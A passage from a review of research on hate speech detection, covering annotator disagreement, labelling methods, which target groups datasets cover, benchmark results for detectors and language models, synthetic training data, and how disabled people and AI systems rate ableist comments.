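| Believes offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
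| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

Annotators' racist beliefs alone account for about a third of the variation between their ratings (R² = 0.57² ≈ 0.32). Their race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups didn't differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

The correlation with racist beliefs may be inflated. The questionnaire partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts says that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. Sap and colleagues also asked for personal opinions, so the differences between annotators are probably larger than they would be under detailed rules.

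In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six people per post. Annotators with racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the link was much weaker. Conservative annotators were more likely to rate posts in African American English, a group of dialects that many Black Americans speak, as offensive and racist. The effect on racism ratings was larger for posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Contrary to what the researchers expected, Black and white annotators did not differ in their ratings of posts in African American English.

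An unrepresentative pool of annotators can therefore lead to both missed hostility towards Black people and false flags on the way some of them write. Sap and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Perspective API. Its toxicity scores for anti-Black posts correlated only weakly with annotators' racism ratings, at 0.29 for annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. The difference just missed statistical significance, so this is weak evidence, and it applies to a 2021 version of the tool.

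In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues sorted American raters into pools by self-described identity and had each pool label the same comments, many of which mentioned those identity groups. Raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labeled the comments that mentioned the groups.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to predict how members of the target group would rate a comment. They used a dataset in which five Americans had rated each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). A version of RoBERTa (2019) given no information about the annotators was off by an average of 0.49 points when predicting the mean rating from all of a comment's annotators, and by 0.76 points when predicting the mean from those in the target group. Some of that difference is noise, because a comment often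 had only one or two raters from the target group, and an average of two ratings is harder to predict than an average of five.

When Fleisig and colleagues also gave the model a description of each annotator, covering demographics and answers to a short survey, the error for target-group members fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The error for individual ratings stayed at 0.88 when the model was given only the person's race, and fell only to 0.87 with the most useful single item, whether the person considered toxic comments a problem. Combining race, that opinion and the person's use of social media lowered it to 0.79, the same as with the full set of demographic details. Like Sap and colleagues' results, this suggests that recruiting by demographic group alone will capture only part of the disagreement.

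### Strict rules or recorded opinions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset makers should decide in advance what they want from annotators. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply a written rule and set aside their own opinions. In descriptive labelling, they give their opinions, and the dataset records the range. Most datasets do neither properly, so their labels don't reflect a clear rule or a meaningful survey of opinion.

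To show the difference, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset as hateful or not. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement very similar to alpha.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

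People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their personal views. Both groups also disagreed among themselves about much the same tweets, so those given the definition probably relied on their own judgment. A dataset's published definition is therefore a poor guide to how consistent its labels are, unless detailed guidelines came with it.

Disagreement is also useful in prescriptive labelling, because every dispute means that an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the dataset's makers can correct either. Outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. Prescriptive labelling suits a platform that has to enforce one policy, such as Facebook, whose moderators reportedly worked from 300 pages of guidelines.

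High agreement doesn't mean the guidelines are good. If they said that jokes are never hateful, annotators could agree perfectly that the post about deaf people and money was not hateful. The disagreement would then be among the people who write the guidelines, and it would not appear in the data. Röttger and colleagues warn that this process can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it.

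Descriptive labelling keeps those views but is expensive, because capturing a population's opinion of a single post takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. Sap and colleagues' 641 participants rated only 15 posts. Three labels per post, as in HateXplain, give only a rough idea of how opinion divides.

### Training on the votes

Developers can train on the votes they already have. The simplest way is with soft labels, which turn the votes into proportions. The post about deaf people is then labelled one-third hateful and two-thirds offensive, and training pushes the detector's probabilities towards those figures instead of towards 100% offensive.

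Davani and colleagues go further and give the detector a separate output layer, or head, for every annotator. The heads share one encoder, which is trained on the whole dataset, but each head learns to predict one person's labels. The detector then outputs the label that most heads predict. Muhumuza and colleagues compared both methods with training on ordinary majority labels, using HateXplain. They used BERT for every method and averaged the heads' probabilities instead of taking a majority vote.

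| Trained on | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| One head per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

*On posts disputed between hateful and offensive.

Soft labels left accuracy unchanged but made the detector less confident in its wrong predictions. Separate heads reduced its confidence further but made it less accurate on disputed posts. On posts that a narrow majority had labeled "offensive", accuracy fell from 45% to 25%, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels.

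Muhumuza and colleagues present the lower confidence in errors as better calibration. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Low confidence in errors doesn't establish this, since a detector that was unsure about everything would show it too. Averaging the outputs of 106 heads that disagree will lower confidence almost automatically.

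Davani and colleagues had better results on the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts labelled by 18 annotators. Separate heads raised BERT's F1 for predicting the majority label from 57.3% to 59.5%. Precision rose from 50% to 59%, but recall fell from 69% to 60%. The new detector missed more hate but raised fewer false alarms, many of which had involved slurs or the names of social groups. A platform that cares most about catching abuse might prefer the old detector.

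The amount of data per person may explain why the method helped on one dataset and not on the other. Annotators of the Gab corpus labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, while Muhumuza and colleagues gave a head to anyone who had labelled at least 50. Two of Davani and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When they trained 18 separate models, each on one person's labels, F1 dropped to 53.5%. On a dataset about emotions, separate heads beat majority labels for two of six emotions, and for four of six after the researchers dropped annotators with few labels, though the differences were small.

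The clearest benefit of separate heads is that they show when people are likely to disagree. The spread of the heads' votes tracked disagreement between annotators better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, the average spread was 0.05 when the detector was right and 0.17 when it was wrong. A platform could send posts with a wide spread to human moderators, but it would miss some errors because their spread was almost zero.

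### Choosing the jury

Soft labels and separate heads don't change who is in the annotator pool. If 10% of annotators are deaf, they supply about 10% of the votes, and the other 90% still outweigh them whether the developer averages the heads' predictions or takes a majority vote. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) therefore built *Jury Learning*, which lets an operator specify the make-up of a 12-person jury, for instance six women and six men, divided equally between four racial groups. The system picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median result.

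Much like film recommendations, the predictions use information about similar people to fill in the ratings a person hasn't given. On the dataset that Fleisig and colleagues also used, predictions of an individual's rating were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. A version given only the groups each person belonged to had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

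The standard model's error was higher for Black annotators (1.12) than for white annotators (0.87) or Asian annotators (0.83). There were fewer Asian annotators than Black annotators, so a group's small share of the pool doesn't by itself explain a high error. With jury learning, the errors for all three groups were between 0.60 and 0.65.

The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-white jurors in these designs was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and the new juries changed 14% of the system's decisions. Those changes are improvements only if the moderators chose the right juries. The same tool would let an operator fill a jury with people who see nothing wrong with racist jokes. But it records the choice of jurors, whereas majority voting relies on whoever signed up to label the data.

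### Whose judgment should count

Fleisig and colleagues argue for listening to the target group because its members suffer the harm and are likely to know most about it. Their knowledge matters most when a post depends on a reference that outsiders miss. A hearing annotator may not know the old accusation that deaf people fake their deafness, and would then read the remark about money as a random insult.

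Whose judgment should decide a label depends on what the label is meant to record. If it records whether a post hurts the people it is about, their ratings are the best evidence available. If it records whether a post breaks a platform's rule, members of the group can explain what the post means, but the rule determines how bad it must be before the platform removes it. Much of the argument over majority voting comes from datasets whose labels were never defined as one or the other.

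Giving the target group the decision also raises practical problems. Its members disagree, for example over slurs that some have reclaimed, so a few annotators can't speak for everyone. Some posts set two groups against each other. An automatic system first has to identify which groups a post is about, and Fleisig and colleagues' model named exactly the right groups for only 58 of 100 comments. They recommend using predicted ratings to find posts that community members should review, but warn against using them instead of recruiting those members.

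Muhumuza and colleagues want annotators from the communities under attack, but only if they volunteer and receive fair pay, clear warnings and mental health support, because the work means reading abuse about oneself for hours. Where a group faces persecution, its members may not be safe identifying themselves to a researcher at all. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 existing datasets and found that the makers of 78 reported nothing about who their annotators were, so nobody can check who was outvoted in those datasets.

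## Which target groups the data cover

Recruiting deaf annotators achieves little if a dataset contains almost no posts about deaf people. A detector trained on that dataset learns from few examples of hostility towards them, and a benchmark made from it barely tests for such hostility. Missing data is therefore a likely cause when a detector fails on a group, but it can't be the only one, because detectors also do badly on some groups that datasets cover well.

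### The groups that researchers name

*The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviews 492 datasets of hateful communication, which includes cyberbullying and toxic comments as well as hate speech. The datasets come from 341 papers published up to March 2022. More than a third of the datasets (178) name no target group. The table shows the most common kinds of target among the rest, and one dataset can count towards several rows.

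| Basis of the hate | Datasets | Share of all 492 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 188 | 38% |
| Gender | 172 | 35% |
| Religion | 158 | 32% |
| Sexuality | 110 | 22% |
| Political affiliation | 92 | 19% |

Disability, age, social class and body image were all rare targets, although the range widened after 2017. Race is the most frequent target in English and German datasets, gender in Spanish and French ones, and religion in Arabic and Turkish ones. Translating datasets to get more training data in another language therefore also changes the mix of targets.

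These figures are based on what papers mention, so a dataset counted as covering race can have hardly any posts about Native Americans. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the three most common of HateXplain's 23 target groups account for 44.4% of its labelled instances, while the ten rarest together account for 2.7%. Each rare group therefore averages 0.27%, or about five posts in a test set of 1,922. The largest group has 894 times as many instances as the smallest. In Measuring Hate Speech, which has 39 groups, that ratio is only 12 to 1. Davidson's dataset doesn't record targets, so calculating a detector's score for each group would require labelling the tweets again.

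### When the definition and the data differ

Yu and colleagues examined 15 widely cited English datasets, comparing the groups in each dataset's definition, the groups its makers took steps to collect or label, and the groups that the hateful posts mention. Only three datasets had labels for exactly the groups in their definitions. Seven named groups in their definitions but did not record which group each post attacked. Two had labels for more groups than their makers had set out to study. The makers of one were studying hostility to foreigners, found many arguments about politicians in their data, and added a label for them. The last three datasets named no groups at any stage.

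Groups that appeared in a definition but had no labels of their own were often scarce in the data or missing. Conversely, in some datasets, up to 16% of the hateful posts mentioned a single kind of target that the makers had never named. Yu and colleagues warn that a detector meant to find hate against women might in practice flag opposition to left-wing politics if the two tend to occur together in its training data.

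To find out whom the posts mention, the researchers searched for words associated with each kind of target. This rough method found no target in 35% of the hateful posts, and 21 of the 33 matches they checked by hand were right.

The search also found disability words in 9% of the hateful posts, as often as words about race, although few dataset makers set out to study disability. In one Reddit dataset, the share was 27%. A likely explanation is that people use old words for intellectual disability to insult anyone, disabled or not. A detector trained on such posts would get many examples of those insults but might still learn nothing about the accusation that deaf people fake their deafness.

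### Why learning may not transfer between groups

Gaps in coverage would matter less if a detector trained on abuse of Muslims could also recognise abuse of deaf people. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of transfer. They built a collection of posts for each of ten target groups, drawing equal amounts of hate from four existing datasets and making every collection 30% hateful. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT (2019), a smaller version of BERT, on one group's collection and tested it on the others.

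F1 was often above 70% when the training and test posts concerned the same group, and below 40% when they concerned different groups. A program that flagged every post would score 46%, because 30% of the posts are hateful. Detectors that scored below 40% must therefore have missed a lot of hate. If such a detector had a precision of 60%, for example, it found fewer than 30% of the hateful posts.

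One explanation is that hate against different groups uses different words. Yoder and colleagues looked for the words most typical of hate against each group. "Oven" and "gas", which refer to the Holocaust, stood out in antisemitic posts, "bomb" and "terrorist" in posts about Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" in posts about LGBTQ+ people, because of disputes over which toilets transgender people may use. A detector trained only on hate against Muslims is therefore unlikely to learn that "oven" can signal hate.

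Detectors transferred better between groups of a similar kind. Those trained on hate about race lost less performance when tested on hate about religion, perhaps because hateful posts blur the two, for instance by treating Muslims and Arabs as one group. Detectors trained on either kind of hate did badly on hate about gender and sexuality. Whether a group was socially dominant mattered less. When Yoder and colleagues removed hate against dominant groups, such as men and white people, from seven datasets, detection improved on two of them. It also improved on two when they removed hate against other groups of similar size, so hate against dominant groups doesn't seem to impair detection more than hate against other groups does.

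The experiment may overstate how much scores fall when a detector is trained on posts about one group and tested on posts about another. Yoder and colleagues duplicated some hateful posts about the smaller groups, apparently before dividing the data, so copies of the same post could be in both the training and test sets. That would raise scores when the training and test groups match. The training sets also differed in size, from 27,960 posts about women to 1,816 about Christians. The ten groups did not include disabled people, because the four datasets had fewer than the required 900 hateful posts about them.

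A detector can fail even when its training data include both the group and the hateful phrase, if the two never appear together. In real posts, comparisons with terrorists are mostly aimed at Muslims, so a detector may learn the pairing instead of the insult. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B (2024) to mark the threatening phrases in PLEAD, a dataset of real posts with labels for the words that name the target, make a threat and so on. Measured by a variant of F1, the model scored 73.8% on other PLEAD posts but only 56.6% on machine-written posts that put familiar phrases in new contexts. It marked "should be shot" as a threat in a post about lesbians but missed it in one about Indigenous Australians. The second post also attributed the view to other people, so the group was not the only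 difference.

To break up stereotyped pairings of targets and expressions, Calabrese and colleagues had language models write about 364,000 posts in which every target appears equally often with every kind of hateful expression, however implausible the combination. They replaced three-quarters of the real training posts with these and tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on new combinations, many of which involved groups or phrases absent from the synthetic posts. Scores rose by about three points, to around 50%. An expert who checked a sample of this test found only 76% of the labels correct, so even a perfect detector would have scored far below 100%. The detectors still needed real posts in training, because training on synthetic posts alone lowered scores on real posts by nearly 30 points.

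### HateCheck: the same sentences for seven groups

Scores for different groups are hard to compare when the posts about each group also differ in wording and difficulty. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *HATECHECK* by writing the same sentences about several groups.

HateCheck tests 29 abilities, chosen from 59 that a detector might need. The choice drew on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the abilities concern kinds of hate, such as threats or disguised spelling, and 11 concern harmless texts that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants", the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". HateCheck leaves out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful, so it has nothing like the post about deaf people and money.

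Most cases come from templates filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators judged each of 3,901 cases. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the case and every other case from the same template, which left 3,728.

They ran the test in December 2020 and January 2021 on two versions of BERT (2018), one fine-tuned on Davidson's dataset and one on Founta's, and on two commercial services, Perspective API's identity attack score and SiftNinja. The table shows accuracy on the 421 templates that name a group.

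| Target group | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

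Perspective's results were almost identical across the groups, but its 80% is only slightly better than the 77% a program would score by flagging everything, since 325 of the 421 templates are hateful. A program that flagged nothing would score 23%, close to SiftNinja's results. Across all of HateCheck, including the reclaimed slurs, Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases but fewer than half of the harmless ones.

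The Founta version of BERT got only 156 of the 421 cases about disabled people right. Even if all 156 were hateful, it missed more than half of the hateful cases about disabled people. The Davidson version did equally badly on cases about women. Because the two detectors share a design, Röttger and colleagues attribute the differences between them to the training data.

The amount of data about a group only partly explains this. Yu and colleagues' word search found disability terms in just 1% of Founta's hateful tweets, which is consistent with the failure of the detector trained on them to protect disabled people. But disability terms appeared in only 3% of Davidson's hateful tweets, and the detector trained on those did as well on disabled people as on most other groups. It failed on women, although gender terms appeared in 23% of the hateful tweets. The labels may explain that failure.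 Most of Davidson's tweets are labelled offensive, and Röttger and colleagues treated those as not hateful in training. If many of them insulted women, the detector may have learned that such insults are not hate.

These scores are now historical. None of the four language models in Wang and Song's 2026 test missed significantly more hate against disabled or trans people than against the other groups. Hy4 missed more hate against women. It also missed hate against immigrants 2.9 points more often, treating some of it as ordinary political opinion. Wang and Song found that in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, its written reasons called the remark personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when it flagged the same sentence about another group. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain these misses, since women are among the best-covered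 targets in hate speech datasets.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a similar result for eight Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models released in 2025. Each model had its highest AUC on hate against LGBTQ+ people or Christians and its lowest on hate against women or Black people. Those last two groups had the largest collections in Yoder and colleagues' study. However, the models were tested on different texts for each group, so hate against women and Black people may simply have been harder to recognise in that data.

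### Llama Guard 3 across 34 groups

HateCheck covers seven groups and mostly simple sentences. HateBenchSet covers 34 groups. Six language models wrote its text in response to three negative prompts and three positive or neutral ones about each group, and people labelled the results (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*). Zhang and colleagues ran the guard model Llama Guard 3 (2024) on HateBenchSet.

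| Basis of identity | F1 | Recall | Precision | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 89.6% | 85.1% | 94.7% | 1,663 |
| Origin | 87.8% | 82.7% | 93.4% | 1,157 |
| Disability | 85.1% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 1,167 |
| Gender | 84.2% | 77.3% | 92.4% | 1,362 |
| Race | 83.4% | 79.5% | 87.7% | 1,578 |
| Sexuality | 78.3% | 73.0% | 84.4% | 911 |
| All | 85.5% | 80.6% | 91.1% | 7,838 |

Scarce data doesn't fully explain the differences in scores, because disability scored higher than gender, race and sexuality despite appearing in far fewer datasets. Scores vary more among individual groups than among these broad categories. Llama Guard 3 did best on texts about Christians, with an F1 of 92.8%, and worst on texts about straight people, with 63.5%. It also scored low for men (73.8%), Native Americans (79.1%) and Asian people (80.2%).

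Public datasets contain little hate against straight people, so scarcity may still have contributed to the lowest score. Social dominance doesn't explain the pattern either, because Christians are also a dominant group in the countries where most English datasets come from. The model and the people who labelled HateBenchSet may also have followed different definitions of hate speech, since definitions disagree on whether attacks on dominant groups count.

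Differences in the share of texts that are hateful explain little of the spread in F1 between groups. F1 rises with that share, which ranged from about 38% to 53% across groups when Becker and colleagues regenerated the dataset with a larger set of models. At Llama Guard 3's overall recall and false positive rate, a difference that large would change F1 by only about two points.

### One detector, four benchmarks

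Zhang and colleagues also compared detectors across four benchmarks. The table shows F1 in percent for some of them.

| Detector | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, BERT version | 75.4 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa (2023) | 82.7 | 71.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | 85.5 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 87.1 | 87.5 | 69.9 | 48.0 |
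| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 89.0 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 88.4 | 83.6 | 77.8 | 62.1 |

Llama Guard 3 scored 29 points lower on Measuring Hate Speech than on HateBenchSet, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unbalanced training data may be responsible, but other differences between the benchmarks would lower scores on their own. About 46% of HateBenchSet is hateful, compared with 26% of the version of Davidson's dataset they used. With the same recall and false positive rate on both, Llama Guard 3's F1 would still have fallen from 85.5% on HateBenchSet to about 80% on Davidson's dataset, which is roughly half of the actual drop to 76%.

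Data preparation matters too. Zhang and colleagues removed all posts labelled offensive from HateXplain and Davidson's dataset, which took out many of the texts that detectors most easily confuse with hate. They kept all of Measuring Hate Speech, whose continuous scale has no such label, so it is the only one of the three with its borderline posts intact. Every language model in the table scored lowest on it. Cardiff-RoBERTa's 90.8% on Davidson's dataset may instead reflect its training, since its developers used 13 hate speech datasets and Davidson's may have been among them.

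### PersonaHate: writing examples for every group

Because real posts about some groups are scarce, Zhang and colleagues had language models write examples for all 34 groups. Models tend to produce repetitive text when given the same request many times, so the researchers varied the imagined speaker.

They began with long posts from a politically extreme 4chan board that Perspective API had scored above 0.7 for identity attack. For each post, GPT-4o wrote a persona, a description of the sort of person who might have written it. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 257,000 personas and added 200,000 ordinary ones from an existing collection. They then selected 2,285 by repeatedly picking the persona least similar to those already chosen.

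Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each persona expressed a positive or a negative view of each group. After the researchers removed refusals, 791,283 texts remained. They counted a text as hateful if at least four of six automatic judges labelled it hateful, which was the case for 13.9% of the texts. They then built a training set of 67,452 texts by taking up to 1,000 hateful texts per group and an equal number of harmless ones.

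Fine-tuning on this set raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B (2024) across the four benchmarks from 70.7% to 78.4%. Detectors already trained on hate speech data gained less. Cardiff-RoBERTa's average rose by half a point, while its score on Davidson's dataset fell by six points. Detoxify's BERT version gained 11 points on HateBenchSet but only 1.5 on HateXplain, and it lost a point on Measuring Hate Speech. HateBenchSet is the benchmark most similar to the new training data, since language models generated both and both cover the same 34 groups.

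Zhang and colleagues tested whether a poorly detected group needs more examples of its own. They picked 12 groups on which Qwen 2.5 0.5B (2024), a very small language model, did badly. They fine-tuned the model once for each group, on about 2,000 texts about that group alone, and once on the full training set. The table shows F1 on HateBenchSet, in percent, for five of the groups and the average for all 12.

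| Target group | No fine-tuning | That group only | All 34 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with physical disabilities | 9.8 | 57.0 | 75.5 |
| Gay people | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| Women | 23.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Average of 12 groups | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

Training on all the groups gave the best results every time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that what a model learns about one target helps with others. This is compatible with Yoder and colleagues' finding that transfer is poor, because the full training set also includes the texts about the group being tested. But the full set is more than 30 times as large as each single-group set, so the better results could come from the variety of the data, its quantity, or both.

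A second experiment with DeBERTa-v3, an encoder from 2021, held the number of texts fixed. With 10,000 texts from one language model, increasing the target groups from five to 34 raised average F1 by 2.3 points according to the paper's table, but by 6.7 according to its prose. With 2,000 texts from all eight models, increasing the groups from one to 34 raised it by 1.8 points in the table and 0.4 in the prose. Covering more groups seems to help, but the size of the gain is uncertain and may be small. These are averages over whole benchmarks, so they don't show how much detection improved for the groups where it was weakest.

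PersonaHate has no age groups, because its makers found hate against an age group hard to define. They also tested detectors on a separate benchmark of newer kinds of hate, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82% for anti-Asian hate and 41% for ageism. The gap could be another effect of poor coverage, but it could also come from the definition of hate speech, since the one Zhang and colleagues gave their automatic judges doesn't list age. If the tested models received the same wording, a model that followed it would have been right to label ageist posts as not hateful.

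### Machine-written texts with machine-made labels

Synthetic data can have the right number of texts for each group and still have worse labels for some groups than for others. Zhang and colleagues had three people check 400 of the PersonaHate texts, and the judges' label matched the human majority on 87% of them. The match was 98% on the 281 texts where all three people agreed, but only about 61% on the 119 where they disagreed.

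Those figures pool all the groups, and other evidence suggests that the accuracy of machine labels varies by group. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini (2025) relabel HateBenchSet and compared its labels with the original human ones. Its F1 was 96% for texts about Christians, but 77% for those about non-binary people, 76% for Black people and 75% for Asian people. It labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. A detector trained on such labels would learn from more mislabelled texts about Asian people than about Christians, even if the data contained equal numbers of texts about each group.

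Llama Guard 3, the model that did so badly on hate against straight people, was one of PersonaHate's six judges. Whenever it misses such hate, four of the other five judges have to call the text hateful for it to be labelled that way. The judges labelled 3.6% of the texts about straight people as hateful, compared with 27% of those about Jews. The language models may have written milder texts about straight people, or the judges may have been less likely to label those texts hateful, and we can't tell which from the percentages. Four of the six judges had also written some of the texts. The model trained on all the groups still improved greatly for men on HateBenchSet, which has human labels, so the data helped despite the flawed judges.

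The models that wrote PersonaHate are also a limited sample. Claude 3 Haiku produced usable text for 12% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 8B for 99%. As a result, five small open models wrote about 95% of the hateful texts. Newer models may produce even less hateful text. When Becker and colleagues repeated the HateBenchSet procedure, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, both from 2025, produced none. Human readers judged 59% of PersonaHate's texts to be human-written, compared with 77.5% of real HateXplain posts. But the texts are monologues by invented characters, with no earlier post to answer and no history between writer and reader. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues offer PersonaHate as training data but recommend testing detectors on text written by people.

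## Hostility towards disabled and transgender people

Few hate speech datasets cover disabled or transgender people well, and much of the hostility that both groups report contains no slur or threat. Some of it takes the form of a compliment or an ordinary pronoun. A detector's results on such texts depend heavily on who labelled them and what the detector had to identify.

### Two hundred comments about disability

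In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) had disabled people, non-disabled people and seven AI systems rate the same 200 comments. Of these, 175 were ableist, meaning they expressed prejudice against disabled people. The researchers collected these from Twitter and Reddit posts in which disabled people called out ableist remarks, and from earlier studies. The other 25 comments either had nothing to do with disability or described someone's own experience of it.

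The 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled raters each rated up to ten comments for toxicity and for ableism, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Three of the AI systems were scoring services: Perspective API, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI's moderation service. These return several scores for each comment, and the researchers kept the highest. The other four were language models from 2024, whose ratings they averaged over 20 trials. The table shows the mean ratings.

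| Rater | Toxicity, ableist comments | Toxicity, other comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Ableism, other comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 3.34 | 1.90 | – | – |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 3.39 | 1.34 | – | – |
| OpenAI moderation service | 4.03 | 2.21 | – | – |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
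| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 | 2.23 |

Disabled people gave the ableist comments an average toxicity score of 7.07, while the scoring services' averages ranged from 3.34 to 4.03. Part of that gap may come from the scales. A Perspective score doesn't measure severity, so a 3 from Perspective doesn't mean the same thing as a 3 from a person. A site could also make up for low scores by lowering its threshold, if the service still ranked the worst comments highest.

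The services did this only moderately well. The rank correlation between their scores and disabled people's toxicity ratings was 0.36 for Perspective, 0.56 for Azure and 0.57 for OpenAI. The language models did no better on the ableist comments, with correlations from 0.36 for GPT-4 to 0.51 for Gemini, although the services' figures may include the 25 other comments, which would raise them. Gemini had the highest correlation of the four models but the lowest average rating. GPT-4's average was much closer to disabled people's, but its correlation was the lowest. A model's average rating can therefore be close to people's even when it ranks the comments differently.

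### Patronising comments and deliberate abuse

Phutane and colleagues classed 113 of the ableist comments as implicit and 62 as explicit, based on apparent intention as well as vocabulary. Implicit comments were patronising remarks, invasive questions and other slights that the writer may not have meant as insults. Explicit comments were deliberately hateful and included slurs, threats and talk of eugenics. The annotators agreed only moderately on how to sort the comments, with a kappa of 0.59.

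Perspective and Azure rated both explicit and implicit comments as significantly less toxic than disabled people did. Phutane and colleagues report a gap about twice as large for implicit comments, but this exaggerates the contrast, because their statistic grows with the number of comments and there were nearly twice as many implicit ones. The language models' ratings of explicit comments didn't differ significantly from disabled people's. For implicit comments, Gemini's ratings were clearly lower than disabled people's, Claude's were slightly lower, and GPT-4's were so close that the difference is significant only in a one-sided test.

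The largest disagreements involved praise. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" a toxicity of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Disabled raters gave "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" an average toxicity of 8.40, while Gemini gave it 2.60.

Most definitions of hate speech wouldn't cover either remark, and few platforms would remove them. A detector that gives such a compliment a low score has missed something hurtful, which matters to a site that wants to warn users before they post, but it hasn't necessarily failed to detect hate speech. The low scores that Perspective and Azure gave to slurs and threats are more serious, because nearly every platform bans those.

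### Toxicity and ableism are different questions

Disabled people gave the ableist comments almost the same average rating for toxicity (7.07) as for ableism (7.15). Claude's average rose from 6.50 for toxicity to 8.23 for ableism, and GPT-4's rose from 6.28 to 7.73, so both rated the comments as more ableist than disabled people did. Llama's ableism rating also rose slightly above disabled people's, to 7.34, and only Gemini's stayed well below.

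So three of the four models could recognise the prejudice when the prompt named it. Their lower toxicity ratings suggest they treated a polite but prejudiced remark as ableist but not very toxic. The instructions may have encouraged this. The people received definitions of both terms, and the one for toxicity, like Perspective's, mentioned comments likely to make someone leave a discussion, as the remark about fashion sense might well make a blind person do. The models received no definitions, so they had to rely on whatever "toxic" usually means in their training data.

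A site that asks a language model only whether comments are toxic may therefore miss ableism that the same model would identify if asked about it directly. The scoring services had no separate ableism score, so their users couldn't check for ableism specifically.

Non-disabled people rated the ableist comments about a point lower than disabled people did for both toxicity and ableism. Phutane and colleagues found no significant difference between non-disabled people's toxicity ratings and those of GPT-4, Gemini or Claude, and they suggest that Gemini and Claude may have absorbed the norms of non-disabled people. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the ratings have the same source. For ableism, the ratings from Claude, GPT-4 and Llama were closer to those of disabled people.

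The comments came from complaints, so the study shows how the systems rate remarks that disabled people already object to, but not how often such remarks occur. On average, each comment had at most six or seven disabled raters, all of whom lived in the United States.

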